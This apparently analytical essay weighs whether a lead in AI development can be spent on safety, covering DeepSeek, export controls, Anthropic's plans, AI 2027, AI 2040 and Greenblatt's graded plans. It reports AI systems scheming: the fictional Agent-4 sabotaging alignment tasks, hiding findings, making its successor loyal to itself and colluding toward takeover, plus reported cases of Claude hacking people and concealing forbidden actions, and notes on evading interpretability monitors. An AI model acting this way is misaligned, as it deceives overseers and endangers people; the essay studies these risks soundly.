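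Much of the technique was also public. Google researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and GRPO is a modification of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. DeepSeek then helped the next followers by publishing its method. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Leaders can read these papers too, and Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of V3's efficiency improvements that they hadn't already found.

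Distillation is another shortcut. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, and they became better at reasoning than the standard versions. OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of copying by hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

Guo and colleagues write that the web pages they used to train V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI's models, although they didn't add any on purpose. They told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest the method works well enough without copying. If Tunstall is right, better security at OpenAI might not have delayed R1 by much, which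 is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to protect a lead with secrecy.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The R1 paper marks five of its contributors as having left DeepSeek, but doesn't list where they went. Nothing in DeepSeek's papers suggests that the company learned about o1 from a former OpenAI employee, so R1 is only weak evidence that staff movement helps a follower catch up.

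A follower that relies on the leader's proof, papers and outputs would slow down if the leader paused, because all three come from work the leader has already done. But DeepSeek also made improvements of its own, so a pause would not have stopped it.

### How less compute turns into a lag

A follower with less compute can also catch up by waiting, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach one standard of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Later estimates are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives threefold a year from better algorithms and 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware. Multiplied together, these cut the cost of a given capability 3.9-fold a year,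 almost the same as Amodei's guess.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the fall in compute at about sixfold a year. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k · ln F + b

The constant k describes how much extra compute helps. The researchers estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. They used these families because the models within each one share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's rise in b therefore lets F shrink by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, while C stays the same.

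Now suppose a leader reaches some capability today, and a follower can use only 1/r as much compute for a training run. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can reach the same level after t years, when g^t = r. This gives:

t = ln r / ln g

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model after t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

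| Annual fall in compute needed | Lag with a third of the compute | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 6 months | 13 months |

The result is very uncertain, because the annual fall could be from 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold depending on which Llama family k is taken from. At 50-fold, the follower with a tenth of the compute would catch up in seven months, and at 1-fold it never would. The estimate also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers didn't have enough data to test.

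The calculation also assumes that the follower gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does, and that the follower's compute stays constant. If that compute doubled each year, the lag would shrink from 15 months to 11. Distillation could shrink the lag further, since the sixfold figure leaves out distilled models.

V3 shows how far a single case can be from the average. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours to train on slightly better chips, about 11 times as many as V3. DeepSeek released V3 about five months after Meta released Llama 3.1, and V3 was at least as good. The formula would predict a lag of 16 months. Part of the reason for the difference is that Llama 3.1 was inefficient. It uses all of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses about a twentieth of its own.

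The most important assumption is that the "tenth of the compute" refers to a single training run. People often apply such ratios to whole countries, but a national total is a poor guide to the largest run a company in that country can do. Suppose China had a tenth of America's AI chips, and the largest American run used 5% of the American total. A Chinese company could match that run with half of China's chips, and its lack of compute would then cause no lag. But it would have far fewer chips left for experiments and serving users.

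Amodei argued that export controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, so R1 didn't show that they had failed. He thought AI smarter than almost all people would need millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle. DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. But the largest training runs may need far fewer than a million chips. Anthropic used no more than about 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models, which is roughly 30 times what V3 needed. At V3's efficiency, a company could do that many operations in two months with 60,000 to 70,000 H800s. The case for the controls therefore depends more on the other uses of chips, such as running experiments and running large numbers of AIs as researchers.

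## Anthropic's plan for a lead of one to two years

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei defended export controls mainly as a way to stop China from getting millions of chips. About a week later, in a February interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, he connected the controls to safety. He imagined the United States two years ahead of China and suggested that it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He and Anthropic have since returned to the idea of a one- to two-year lead, but by 2026 they wanted it mostly for other purposes.

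The plan works only if export controls leave Chinese labs with so much less compute that their models fall a year or more behind. American developers then have to use that lead to slow down, and safety researchers have to produce something useful in the extra time.

### How the plan changed between 2025 and 2026

Opponents of American safety laws often say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument is "absolutely correct". He reasoned that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, but American developers would still need to guard against the dangers of their own systems.

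Amodei preferred holding China back with export controls to speeding up American development, because speeding up would leave less time to be careful. He still expected the United States to need some acceleration. He presented this as a guess and admitted that it "may be futile".

Two months later, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they might "spend" on interpretability, meaning tools that show what happens inside a model. He didn't say how large a part. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach very powerful AI at the same time, which he thought would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

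Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, compares two scenarios for the competition with China. Anthropic writes that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the US government closes the loopholes in its controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. It puts the existing lead at "at least several months". In the good scenario, China would not match an American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, which is close to how Anthropic describes the present.

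Anthropic's paper does not propose using the lead to slow down. In the good scenario, American labs are still releasing much more capable models in 2028, and their lead is growing. Anthropic says the lead would give "critical breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms", so the time is mainly for governments. Most of the other benefits concern security and trade, such as stronger cyber defences, a larger market for American AI and more leverage over Beijing.

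Anthropic gives two safety reasons for wanting a lead. It warns that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments may be reluctant to regulate them. It also wants to discuss safety with Chinese experts, and expects those talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. This is a more modest use of a lead than the one Amodei described in 2025, since it makes ordinary precautions easier but sets no time aside for research. Anthropic also says the competition has no finish line. If so, it is hard to say when anyone should use up a lead, because there will always be a reason to keep it.

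In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also treats the lead as a matter of security. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and denies them to adversaries. He doesn't mention using a lead to gain time for safety work.

Anthropic was still interested in slowing down, though. On 4 June, three weeks after the *2028* paper, the company called for a multilateral system of AI arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

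### From export controls to a lead

Controls have clearly made advanced chips scarcer in China. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

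Amodei always expected some smuggling. He told ChinaTalk about an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had some 10,000 chips it could not have bought legally in China. But he didn't think China could get a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. In the largest case in Anthropic's paper, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At Amodei's prices, those servers would contain tens of thousands of chips, which fits his prediction.

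Rented chips turned out to be a bigger loophole than he had suggested. In the interview, he was less worried about Chinese companies using American-owned data centers because the United States could cut off their access at once. He said it would eventually have to stop the practice at scale. But a company that loses access keeps the models it has already trained. By May 2026, Anthropic was citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centers came only in November.

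If the controls did produce an 11-fold gap in compute, a lead of one to two years would be plausible. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would be about 16 months behind (ln 11 / ln 6 ≈ 1.34 years). The lag would be about 26 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and 13 months if it fell ninefold.

However, the 11-fold gap is a national total, and a Chinese company could still concentrate its chips on one big run. Anthropic replies that labs also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage slows that work too. It also points out that Chinese AI executives call compute their main constraint. They probably mean it, but wanting to buy more chips also gives them a reason to stress the shortage.

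Distillation is the other way Chinese labs stay close. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the average American lead at six to nine months. He thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

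That would reach only the lower half of Anthropic's target range, even if the company stopped distillation completely. Chhabra said it was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week, which suggests that stopping it completely would be very hard. His estimate is difficult to check because nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how good their models would be without American outputs. Anthropic was asking Congress for tighter controls at the time.

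The controls may not hold China back for long, either. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical period would be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises this timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, noting that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now says 2028. If transformative AI takes another decade, the controls might mainly encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

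Ding's evidence comes from technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. It has less bearing on how fast AI models improve, and a reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers whether AI could speed up its own development. A plan to finish safety work in time depends more on how fast models improve than on how fast businesses adopt them.

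### From a lead to a slowdown

Even with a two-year lead, someone would have to make American companies slow down. In a footnote to the April 2025 essay, Amodei writes that he is "quite skeptical" that this is possible even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is so valuable. He compares it to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He thinks a slowdown would be just barely possible if there were truly compelling evidence of danger.

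This doubt is a serious problem for the plan, because export controls do nothing about competition between American labs. Amodei had suggested a possible solution in the interview. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all have to obey American law, so one law could slow them all down. Nothing similar binds the United States and China, and he guessed that treaties between them might make things 10% safer.

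In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a law of roughly this kind. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block deployment of any that posed unacceptable risks. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it wouldn't by itself stop a developer from training the next one, as a safety pause requires.

Amodei's condition about evidence creates another difficulty. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, but he also wanted the slowdown to develop interpretability. The tools would have to work fairly well before anyone agreed to a pause to improve them.

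A weak tool might be enough to start a pause, since it only has to catch one model doing something alarming. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that these methods can demonstrate misalignment but says that a failure to find any "tells us little". A developer that paused after a bad result would therefore need much better tools to know when it was safe to continue.

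Evidence from real use has grown since 2025, when Amodei could point only to somewhat artificial experiments and to behaviour that looked vaguely like cheating on tests. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People can disagree about what such incidents mean. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers one dispute, over incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. Anthropic told Congress that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back.

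Mowshowitz's post also covers an exchange about whether Anthropic behaves like a company that wants to slow down. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed signs that it doesn't, including deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively from the frontier. He listed the delay of Claude Mythos among the sacrifices the company had made for safety. That delay shows that a leading company can hold back a product, but Anthropic clearly kept developing models, since it released Claude Fable 5 only two months after launching Mythos Preview.

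How much of their lead American labs would lose by pausing depends on what Chinese labs did in the meantime. The table shows the lead that would remain after American labs stopped completely for six months.

| Lead before the stop | Chinese labs at full speed | Chinese labs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's example: 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| Anthropic's target for 2028: 12 to 24 months | 6 to 18 months | 9 to 21 months |
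| Chhabra's estimate without distillation: 12 to 18 months | 6 to 12 months | 9 to 15 months |
| Chhabra's estimate of the actual lead: 6 to 9 months | 0 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |

If Chinese labs rely on American models as heavily as Anthropic says, it may be more realistic to assume that they would progress at half speed during an American pause than at full speed. Cutting off distillation would lengthen the lead, but Chinese labs would have to learn to make progress independently, so a pause would slow them down less.

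### What the time would have bought

Engineers train a model's abilities into a network of billions of numbers instead of programming them line by line. Nobody can tell just by looking at the numbers why the model gives a particular answer, so interpretability researchers try to work this out. The network is made of units called neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable idea, but most respond to several unrelated ideas, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers can use a method called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a single concept.

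Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found probably covered about 3% of the model's concepts at most. Researchers had begun to trace how features affect one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. By April 2025 researchers had found only a small number of these chains of features, called circuits, by hand, and they expected a model to have millions.

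Amodei hoped this would lead to something like an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. In an early trial, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw for other teams to find. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's forecast in the same essay was less ambitious. He would "bet strongly" that researchers could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, at least three years earlier. That gap is longer than the longest lead he hoped for, and he wanted to spend only part of that lead. If such AI arrives in 2028 instead, the gap could be as short as two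 years, which would still use up the whole lead. Amodei thought partial progress would also help, since every advance makes it easier to find some problems.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but that over the year to December 2026 it moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding has proved difficult to get. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team says they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

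This doesn't quite mean that Anthropic has failed to reach its 2027 goal of detecting problems. Detection may not require a full understanding, and the new priorities could be a faster way to achieve it. But if the tools can't yet serve as the main defence, they probably can't reliably detect most problems either. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could make measurable progress on, as Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Since two leading teams came to similar conclusions, the difficulty is probably due to the subject rather than how one company managed its research.

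Amodei still considers the work essential. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that how well developers can look inside a model is one factor in whether people lose control of it.

About 20 months passed between Amodei's essay and Lindsey's update, more than three times the six months Amodei had imagined spending. Anthropic did not develop its MRI in that time, and probably wouldn't have with another six months at the same pace. But the extra six months could have produced some of the nearer-term work the team now favours, such as better monitors and investigations into why a model misbehaved.

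Researchers might also get more done in a six-month pause than in six ordinary months, because the models would stop changing. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers currently have to improve their tools just to keep up. In a pause they could catch up, and their companies could give them some of the compute that normally goes to training.

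But developers couldn't simply scan a model, retrain it and scan it again until it looked safe. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam that checks whether the training worked. Each time developers use the results to adjust the training, they leak a little information about the exam, and the model may eventually pass without being safe. He therefore recommends using interpretability sparingly on important models, which limits how much a developer could do in six months.

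### Whether seeking a lead provokes the race

The *2028* paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called it "inexplicably ill-timed". The newspaper's article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* describes the paper as lobbying by an expensive company worried about cheaper rivals, and notes that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more than DeepSeek's. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But the newspaper explicitly sets aside the merits of the proposals, so it doesn't answer the claims about smuggling and distillation.

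A better objection, which critics also made to Aschenbrenner's project, is that trying to get far ahead encourages a race. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese AI companies can compete only in a small group of autocracies, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage" serves as a deterrent. Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to spend more on chips and little reason to trust an American offer to cooperate on safety. Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine such cooperation, especially if countries rely on features built into chips to verify that others are keeping an agreement. Such verification would be difficult if China had switched to its own chips.

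Amodei answers, as Aschenbrenner does, that China will race anyway. He told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. Anthropic adds that China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls, so the controls didn't start China's effort, but they could still have made it larger.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues which found that, in some conditions, having more competing teams reduces the danger. That result concerns the number of teams, not how far apart they are, so it is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's plan.

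Another point in ChinAI strengthens the case for a pause. Anthropic expects armies to start using new AI capabilities within weeks, which would make every month of a lead very valuable and hard to give up. Ding thinks this will take much longer, and that China adopts new technology more slowly than the United States. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at about half the American rate. If Ding is right, the United States could let China come closer in AI models without losing much power, and a six-month pause would be less risky than Amodei fears.

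## AI 2027 and AI 2040, from a lead of months to an agreement

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hoped the leader would be a year or more ahead. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors imagine a lead of only two months. Their month-by-month story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research. In October 2027 OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using its best model, which may be working against it. If the company keeps using the model, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, but if it spends its lead on safety work, people stay in control.

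The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, wrote AI 2027 as a forecast. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their notes that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AI to match people across most kinds of work, though their median estimates were later, between 2028 and 2035.

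### How the lead changes

| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months behind | China has only 12% of the world's AI compute |
| February 2027 | Has a copy of OpenBrain's best model | Chinese spies steal it |
| August 2027 | 2 months behind | OpenBrain's AIs speed up research more than DeepCent's do |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain continues | 3 months behind | OpenBrain keeps its advantage in compute and models |
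| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | About level | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model |
| February 2028, if OpenBrain slows down | Slightly behind | OpenBrain has taken over its American rivals' compute |

AI 2027 cites DeepSeek R1 for comparison, and it too puts the true gap there at more than one month. Its forecast of a six-month gap in 2026 has held up well, since scaling01 estimated about the same for Kimi K3.

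In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. AI 2027 describes each model by how much it speeds up the search for better algorithms. In early 2026, OpenBrain's research goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. It goes three times as fast in January 2027 and ten times as fast by June.

The theft of Agent-2 interrupts this in February 2027, when Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy OpenBrain's best model from about 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent no longer needs to build a model of that quality, but it still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and it has half as much compute as OpenBrain. By August, DeepCent's AIs speed up its research tenfold, a speedup OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's speedup is 25-fold by then.

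At these speeds, OpenBrain's two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, but as in Aschenbrenner's plan, the leader gets no extra time to stop and think.

### The decision

In September OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. An older model tests it by adding random noise to copies of it, and the noisy copies do better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been sabotaging its work on those tasks. Monitoring of its internal activity also suggests that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

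The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have its predecessor design something more transparent. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that because DeepCent is two months behind, slowing down would give up the American lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

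The committee votes 6–4 in both endings but with opposite results, so two members' votes decide the outcome. The committee's evidence is well short of the "truly compelling" kind that Amodei thought a slowdown would need.

### If OpenBrain keeps its lead

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

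So OpenBrain never spends the lead on anything. The two countries build AI-designed weapons until 2029, when their AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs themselves. The AI that this deal produces kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

### If OpenBrain spends its lead

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret AI models and has been hiding the results. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

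The company builds a replacement, Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned. But researchers can now try a training method, read the model's thoughts to see which goals it has picked up, and try again. By January 2028 they have built Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

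OpenBrain therefore needs about three months to get back to where it was, while American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%. The formula from the first section gives a final lead of 2 + 3(0 − 0.75) = −0.25 months, so the slowdown uses up the whole lead. This is close to the result in AI 2027, where the two companies are about level in December.

OpenBrain recovers because the government helps it get more compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. By February OpenBrain's AIs speed up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. The government can do this only once, because there would be no American rivals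 left to absorb if OpenBrain slowed down again.

The extra time is short, too. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. Three months is enough in the story only because AIs do nearly all the work. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it alone.

The slowdown doesn't make the rival any safer. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses an alignment method that won't delay it much and hopes it works. The method fails, and China's misaligned AI later makes a secret deal with the American one and betrays the Chinese government.

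### What the good ending depends on

A lot has to go right. The warning signs have to appear in time, although AI 2027 calls it very plausible that OpenBrain would never have noticed Agent-4's scheming. The committee has to act on circumstantial evidence. The heads of rival companies have to accept a merger without going to court. Reading a model's thoughts in English has to reveal its goals reliably. China has to decide against going to war over the American advantage, which it considers doing. The committee members also have to resist using superintelligence to seize power, and AI 2027 leaves open whether they eventually give up control.

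AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better of the two choices but doesn't recommend the plan. Its writers started with the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the likeliest way to avoid disaster from the same starting point. They found the good ending harder to write and went through several versions. They concede that it rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment and call it a way to "muddle through". Anthropic and OpenAI seem to them to be aiming for something similar, though most people they have spoken to at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all.

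### Doubts about the two-month lead

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later questioned that gap. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and presents a new scenario in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month. In June 2026, the real gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was too small to measure reliably.

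The slowdown in AI 2027 would be much harder if OpenBrain had two rivals one month behind. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model in October, and the government doesn't close its rivals' projects until November, so OpenBrain could lose first place in between. To prevent this, the government would have to close those projects before the slowdown, when the case for doing so was weaker.

The lead could also disappear without anyone deciding to spend it. *AI 2027 Response*, a reader's critique, estimates that if Agent-4 doubted its successor would share its goals, there is a 58% chance it would delay that successor by three months or more, long enough for DeepCent to catch up. *AI 2027* partly anticipates this. Its Agent-4 also holds back research that would lead to its replacement, but it soon works out how to make the next model loyal to itself, and Agent-5 is ready by November.

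### Plan A and where its time comes from

In *AI 2027*, China seeks a joint slowdown in August, and again late in the year in both endings. Aschenbrenner expected a large lead to make China willing to negotiate, and in this scenario even a small lead is enough. But because the American side is ahead, it refuses in August and, in the race ending, refuses again late in the year. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level and discuss an agreement, but neither trusts the other to keep it.

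AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is about making such an agreement work. This time the group recommends a plan, which it calls Plan A. (The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses similar letters for a different set of plans.) In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group doesn't predict that this will happen, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

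Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so that each can take time over safety without worrying that the other will race ahead. In the formula L + T(p − f), they keep p and f equal, so the lead stays the same however long the slowdown lasts. Even countries that start level can therefore slow down without falling behind. OpenBrain's two-month lead allowed a delay of four months, whereas Plan A is supposed to allow ten years.

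hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the steps:

1. Each country declares its AI compute.
2. The whole world stops training new models. Companies can keep running existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training starts again under joint rules known as Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

Once training resumes, the rules prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion. The aim is for AI to keep improving at something closer to its historical pace, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told them that losing control of AI was more likely than not if the present race continued, because progress would be too fast for people to understand the systems they were building.

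Publishing algorithms is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to guard them like military secrets. A company that has to publish a breakthrough can't keep the advantage for itself, so it has less reason to race for one. Outside researchers can also check how the leading models work. But anyone who is cheating gets the same information.

### How each side would check the other

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, explains how the countries would find the chips. Investigators would use customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, to help trace the chips to their final locations. The group estimates this would locate 98.5% of existing AI chips.

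The two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centers called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. Monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing, and the auditors would check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. This equipment doesn't fully exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one to two years to prepare. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that some work has started on retrofitting data centers to run models but not train them, and that much remains to be done.

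Plan A therefore takes time to set up before it can provide any extra time. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence can arrive as little as three months after the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned. Governments that waited for such a discovery before developing the equipment would start far too late.

The missing 1.5% of chips would probably allow only slow secret research. *AI 2027* assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research roughly 5% as fast. On that assumption, someone who secretly held all the missing chips could work at 1.5% of the previous speed, or somewhat faster with the help of published algorithms. But a secret project would keep advancing during a pause, so a longer pause carries more risk. This is a good reason to restart training under supervision instead of stopping indefinitely. Plan A therefore still relies on the monitored projects' lead over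 any hidden ones.

### What remains of the American advantage

The United States would give up much of its lead in algorithms, because Chinese companies could read everything American companies discovered. It would keep its larger stock of chips, which could still be valuable because the group wants most later progress to come from bigger training runs. But the joint rules would limit how either country used its compute.

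An American advantage is probably most useful before the deal, when it gives China a reason to sign. It also tempts the United States not to sign, as it does the fictional President. Plan A works only if American leaders agree to stop while they think they are winning.

The two sides would also need a way to deal with cheating later. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which means putting data centers where they are easy to destroy, some of them in other countries. Each side could then destroy the other's compute if the other broke the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence rests on weapons that survive a first strike, but vulnerable data centers would give each side a reason to attack or seize them early, perhaps after a false alarm. Friedman adds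 that the host countries have interests of their own. He still thinks smaller forms of cooperation with China are possible, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for specific dangers.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about research but calls the plan only half a deal, arguing that it explains in great detail how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two governments would have to decide together, for years, which models were safe enough to train. Even the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which had ten votes and answered to only one country, split 6–4.

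*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven of the ways the group's plan could fail, starting with the collapse of the initial treaty and verification technology that proves harder to build than expected. The group believes the treaty is politically feasible but isn't fully confident.

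## Greenblatt's plans graded by lead time

AI 2040's Plan A depends on an agreement between governments, which may never come. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) gives a different plan for each level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to reduce the danger. Less political will leaves less time for safety work. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. He also estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems take power from people.

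| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | Main work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handover to AI | Between A and D |
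| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of AI with limited compute, and preparing a handover that might be safe | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will | 75% |

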